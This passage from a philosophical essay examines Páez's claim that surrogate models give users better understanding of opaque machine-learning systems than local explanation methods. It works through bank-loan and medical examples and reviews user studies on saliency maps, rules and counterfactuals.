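They explicitly allow for false models. Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a checkerboard and anyone unhappy with their neighbours moves to a random empty square. Real cities are not checkerboards, and the model leaves out discrimination and economic inequality. But it shows that a highly segregated city can emerge even if people only want their own group to make up at least a third of their neighbourhood, because each move changes the neighbourhood for others and may prompt them to move too. Researchers have varied many of the false assumptions and usually got the same result, which is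 some reason to think the result does not depend on those assumptions.

So Páez can defend surrogate models without rejecting factivity. He needs only the claim that a false model can support true answers, as Ben's formula does for positive inputs. The answers must still be true, because his own criterion is success, and a user who gets the what-if questions wrong has not succeeded.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also require that the dependence cited in an explanation match a real one closely enough. Suppose a surrogate sorts loan applicants by postcode, while the network uses income. The surrogate's outputs will match the network's as long as postcode and income are correlated, but a poor applicant who relied on it would wrongly conclude that moving to a rich district would get her the loan.

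### Use without understanding, and understanding without use

A person might use a system well by rote. A bank clerk could follow a card that lists which applications to put through the network and which to send to a manager, and save the bank a great deal of money. Páez does not discuss such cases, but his definition suggests that profiting from a system in this way is not enough for understanding it, because the clerk is not using any knowledge of the system's parts and how they depend on one another. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski draw a similar line for scientists who run simulations that others have built. These scientists may be unable to say what would happen if part of the simulation changed, or where it stops applying.

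A clerk who can query the network at will is a harder case. She can answer any what-if question about its outputs by running it, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would treat a person and an external tool as a single subject that understands. By that standard, she and the network together understand its outputs perfectly, although the network is as opaque to her as ever. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that she still can't say what would happen if someone altered the network itself, but most people who use a surrogate model can't say that either. Páez would do better to require that users make their inferences without running the network.

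Other people understand a system but can do nothing with it. The refused applicant may understand that her two missed payments counted against her but have no way to erase them. She passes the what-if test because she can say that the network would have approved her with a clean record. But she may fail a test of whether she can repair, exploit or game the system, since these take money, access or technical skill as well as understanding.

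In his notes, Páez mentions two opposing views but answers neither. Emily Sullivan has argued against the claim that understanding shows itself as a skill. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed an influential counterfactual method, separate understanding from use and want explanations to help people "act rather than merely understand". Páez's account is easiest to defend if correct what-if inference is the criterion for understanding and practical success is only evidence that someone meets it.

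## Judging XAI methods by what users understand

If people show their understanding by what they can do, researchers can compare XAI methods by testing what users can do after using each one. Páez expects surrogate models to do better than local methods. A surrogate such as a rule list, short decision tree or linear model shows the original model's main features together and how they combine to affect the output. With a tree, users can also work out what would happen in other cases by following a different branch. A local method's list of the features that mattered in one decision doesn't give users this overall view or let them work out other cases.

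### False but useful models

Páez's main example is a list of rules for predicting strokes, from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015). The researchers studied 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. From more than 4,000 recorded drugs and conditions, their algorithm produced seven rules, which a doctor reads from the top until one applies. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body has a 58.9% risk of stroke. Anyone else with a cerebrovascular disorder has a 47.8% risk. Patients who match none of the specific conditions have a risk of 4.6% if they are 70 or younger and 8.7% if they are older.

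Letham and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. The rule list scored 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, a scoring system that doctors already used. A random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, scored 0.774. Doctors would therefore lose little accuracy by using the rule list instead of the random forest.

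But the list is not a surrogate, because Letham and colleagues trained it on patients' records, not on the outputs of an opaque model. In Páez's definition, M(x) ≈ f(x), f is the opaque model, and here there isn't one. The same is true of his example of a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Both examples better support a rival proposal by Cynthia Rudin, one of Letham's co-authors, to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place.

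Páez quotes Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. For example, if a bank's decision tree matched all of its network's outputs, the bank should use the tree to make its decisions and switch off the network. A surrogate is therefore needed only if it is sometimes wrong. Páez accepts these errors as long as the surrogate is "true enough" for the user's purpose.

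Páez also cites *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, in which Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built a genuine surrogate. Their opaque model was a random forest that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Their algorithm generates artificial patients who resemble the real ones, runs the forest on them, and uses the outputs to choose each question in a decision tree.

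Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the resulting tree classified those with nail fungus, or one of several other diagnoses unrelated to diabetes, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably recently seen a doctor who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest and in the data. This is a good example of what Páez hopes for, because a simple model that is strictly speaking false revealed a problem in a complicated one.

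### Toy surrogate models

Páez develops the idea in a later paper, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024). A toy surrogate is a surrogate model simple enough for people without technical training to use. It resembles the toy models of science, such as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, but its target is another model rather than something in the world.

Páez argues that toy surrogates fit neither standard kind of idealization. Galilean idealizations make a calculation manageable, and scientists hope to remove them as their methods improve. Adding detail to a surrogate until it matched the network would only reproduce the network that needed explaining. Aristotelian idealizations keep only the true causes that make a difference. Surrogates cannot all do this, because several may be equally accurate while relying on different features. Páez concludes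 that whether a surrogate represents its target well depends partly on who is using it and why.

Páez reaches this conclusion too quickly. He says that surrogates have no "ground truth" to match, citing a remark by Letham and colleagues that many interpretable models may predict equally well. They were writing about models trained on data, but a surrogate has to match a network that someone can run. If one surrogate tree uses postcode and another uses income, the bank can change an applicant's postcode and see whether the network's output changes.

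The paper's most useful addition is to require that a toy surrogate approximate its target reasonably well and that user studies show people can interpret it. Its features must also mean something to its users. Letham's list is not a surrogate, and it would also fail the user-study requirement, because the researchers judged its interpretability by comparing it with existing medical scores and did not test it on doctors.

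Páez also considers what different people need from the diabetes tree, and thinks patients benefit most because they can see which habits to change. The nail fungus example shows why this is risky. A patient who took the tree as medical advice might conclude that an infected toenail would protect her from diabetes, when it would only change the forest's prediction.

### A tree that is right 90 times out of 100

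Suppose the bank builds a short tree that asks about income and missed payments. It compares the tree with the network on 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Tree and network agree | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The network requires an income of 30,000 euros from employees but 45,000 from the self-employed. The tree requires 30,000 from everyone. Ten self-employed applicants earn between 30,000 and 45,000 euros and have no missed payments, so the tree approves them and the network refuses them.

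The tree's fidelity is 90%, so a loan officer who follows it correctly will predict the network's output 90% of the time. But her success can differ from the tree's fidelity. If she misreads the tree for five of the employees, her success falls to 85% while the tree's fidelity stays the same. If she learns from experience that the network is stricter with the self-employed, she may do better than the tree.

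Neither figure shows whether she understands the network well enough for her purpose. The tree perfectly predicts decisions about employees, but it is no better than a coin toss for self-employed applicants. An auditor who used it to check whether the bank treats the two groups alike would get the wrong answer, because the tree doesn't use employment status. At a branch where half the applicants were self-employed, the tree's fidelity would fall to 75% if the agreement within each group stayed the same.

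Páez can say that the tree is true enough for the officer and not for the auditor. But the tree might still meet both of his requirements, because 90% sounds like a reasonable approximation and users would do well on a test drawn from these 100 applicants. He needs to require researchers to test a surrogate on the cases and what-if questions that matter for a particular use.

A local method could also find what the tree misses. A counterfactual method, for example, might show that the network would have approved a self-employed applicant who earns 38,000 euros if she had been an employee.

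### The case against local methods

Páez first objects that local methods are unstable. He cites research showing that small changes in the input can drastically change the results of counterfactual methods. In the toy-surrogate paper, he also describes an experiment in which researchers shifted all the input data by a constant. The shift did not affect the model's performance, but several methods then misidentified which features mattered.

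An applicant would have good reason to distrust advice that changed completely when her income rose by one euro, but surrogates can be unstable too. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical when the algorithm used 2,000 samples, and 67% when it used 20,000. Páez says a small change in the training data can alter an entire tree.

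Páez also objects that counterfactual methods have no principled way to decide which change in the input is smallest. Suppose a network would approve an applicant if she earned 4,000 euros more, or if she had missed one payment instead of two. To say which change is smaller, someone has to decide how many euros equal one missed payment.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, knew of no user study establishing which measure best matches people's own sense of distance. They point out that a counterfactual can be very close and still make no sense, such as one that describes a house with 2.312 rooms. The smallest change may not be the most helpful either, since in one series of studies people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features to those that changed one. This is a problem for a method that gives a single answer, but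 less of a problem if the bank shows the applicant several options.

Many counterfactual methods also treat the inputs as causally independent, so an applicant who follows the advice might change something else in the process and be refused again. Páez cites Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who argue that people need causal knowledge to reverse a decision but admit that it is rarely available. He infers that people also need surrogates. This does not follow, because a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs does not contain the missing causal knowledge. In the later paper he accepts this and calls surrogates a first step towards causal knowledge. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further than Páez, arguing that helping people understand a decision is ethically preferable to telling them how to reverse it.

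Páez's best objection is that users can learn from local methods what would change an output, but not why. A saliency map may highlight a dog's ears, but the user can't tell from it whether the network would recognise a dog whose ears were hidden. The user has to guess how far what the map shows about one picture applies to others. With a tree, the user can at least see which cases each rule is supposed to cover, though the self-employed applicants show that the rule may not hold for all of them.

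### What the experiments found

Páez complains that AI researchers show little interest in whether non-experts understand their counterfactual methods. He cites Keane and colleagues, who found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers (31%). The figure is correct, but he leaves out their finding that most of these studies showed counterfactuals to be useful. Keane and colleagues also cite an earlier survey which found that only 5% of XAI papers evaluated interpretability, so research on counterfactuals may have neglected users less than the rest of the field. Only 7 of the 100 papers proposing a counterfactual method compared it with another in a user study, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between methods.

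User studies were still rare in 2025. Ashley Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included some form of human study.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict an image classifier's output. The 64 participants had a technical background. For each of 14 new pictures, they looked at 12 similar examples with the network's results and predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse. Half of them also saw saliency maps for the examples. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1%, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

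Páez is fair to quote the researchers' conclusion that the maps gave "very limited help", but he does not mention that they gave measurable help. He also says that users had difficulty predicting the "explanation" for new cases, when they were actually predicting the network's output.

The details support his worry about local methods. Features such as legs and ears made up 83.9% of the features listed by participants who saw maps, against 54.6% for those who didn't. Yet noticing these features did little to help them predict new outputs. Across all groups, participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these deliberately difficult pictures. They were worst at predicting its mistakes, which users most need to anticipate.

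van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples. They asked 45 people to imagine that they had diabetes and were receiving advice on their insulin dose from a computer system. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, such as the temperature at which the advice would have been different. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been. The third group saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that had decided it.

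People who had seen rules were better at naming the decisive factor (p < 0.001), but not significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264). They also had a stronger sense of understanding the system than people given no explanation. Across all participants, this sense of understanding did not correlate significantly with performance on either test, which supports Páez's preference for testing what people can do.

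Páez misdescribes the experiment in other respects. He says that it tested global methods and compared counterfactuals with rules that contained no counterfactuals. But both kinds of explanation concerned a single piece of advice and contrasted it with an alternative. The rules stated directly what would have changed the advice, so they were closer to ordinary counterfactuals than the explanations that used examples. The researchers had also written the explanations themselves, for a fictitious system. Like Páez, though, they attribute the poor results to explanations that cover one decision and leave out the underlying causes.

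In the other experiment Páez cites, from 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, with different kinds of explanation, and tested their understanding. People who were told why the system had behaved as it did understood it better and trusted it more than people who were told why it had not behaved in some other way. Páez takes this as evidence that decision rules are better than counterfactuals. But explanations of why a system did something in a particular case are local too. Keane and colleagues also report that every kind of explanation in the experiment improved performance compared with none.

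These three experiments give reasons to doubt that local methods are enough, but they do not show that surrogates are better, because none of them compared a surrogate of an opaque model with a local method.

Bastani and colleagues tested their surrogate on people, though not against a local method. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning both a 31-node tree and a rule list for the diabetes model. The students answered more questions correctly with the tree (p = 0.02). On one question about which rules applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly with the rule list, compared with 91% on the corresponding question with the tree.

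But the questions were about what followed from the tree or the list, so they tested whether students understood the surrogate, not the forest. The researchers therefore checked four of the answers against the forest. All four were correct for the tree, and three were correct for the list. This is encouraging, but four questions are too few to reveal a weakness like the one involving the bank's self-employed applicants, and the students were not the lay users Páez has in mind.

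A direct test would give one group a surrogate, another group counterfactuals and a third group no explanation, all for the same opaque model. All three groups would then predict the model's outputs for new inputs, including cases where the surrogate is wrong.

### Other standards

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended XAI methods such as LIME against the charge that they merely rationalise a model's outputs. He compared them to idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their targets but can still give people genuine understanding. Páez uses the same idea to defend surrogates, so he cannot reject local methods just because they simplify. He has to show that they leave out things their users need. But the bank's tree also leaves out something that some users need, so this argument does not favour global methods in general.

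Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations in XAI to be testable. The bank's tree implies that employment makes no difference once income and missed payments are fixed. The bank can test this by changing "self-employed" to "employee" in an applicant's file and running the network again. For the ten applicants in dispute, the output changes, so the claim is false. This test catches an error that the 90% figure does not reveal, but Páez also needs a test of whether anyone can understand or use the tree.

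Jessica Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision. Suppose an application costs 50 euros and the ten self-employed applicants apply because the tree wrongly predicts approval. Together they lose 500 euros. If the tree had instead wrongly predicted that ten people would be refused, they might have missed out on loans worth much more to them. The tree's fidelity would be 90% in both cases, but the losses from relying on it would be very different.

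This approach is close to Páez's emphasis on successful use, and it requires researchers to specify that use. But people can make better decisions without understanding, as the example of the bank clerk who worked from a card shows.

Van der Waa and colleagues measured decisions in a second experiment with 45 other people. This time the system's advice was correct only two thirds of the time, and participants chose the dose themselves. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong, and did not make significantly more correct decisions. A bank that tested only whether customers accepted its explanations could easily conclude that they understood when they had only been persuaded.

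### Small surrogates for language models

Páez draws most of his examples from models that classify images or rows of data, such as medical and loan records. Language models are harder to approximate with a small tree, because a tree needs a fixed set of features and usually a small set of outputs, while a language model can take and produce almost any text. The effects of its input words and word pieces also depend heavily on context. Páez says toy surrogates work only when the features mean something to users, and users would learn very little from a question such as "is the 40th word 'not'?"

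A surrogate could still work for a narrow task. Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort customers' letters into urgent and routine. Staff could record whether each letter mentions a missed payment, a bereavement or a deadline, and fit a short decision tree to the model's decisions. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (2024), Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues evaluated XAI methods for this kind of task with both objective measures and user studies, so researchers could test such a tree the way Páez recommends.

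The tree would describe only how the model sorts these letters, and it would depend on the staff choosing the right features. If the model treated letters in poor English as routine, a tree without a question about language would not show this, just as the loan tree did not show how the network treated the self-employed. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody could list all the relevant features in advance. Its users would need many small surrogates for different tasks, or methods that examine the model's internal workings.
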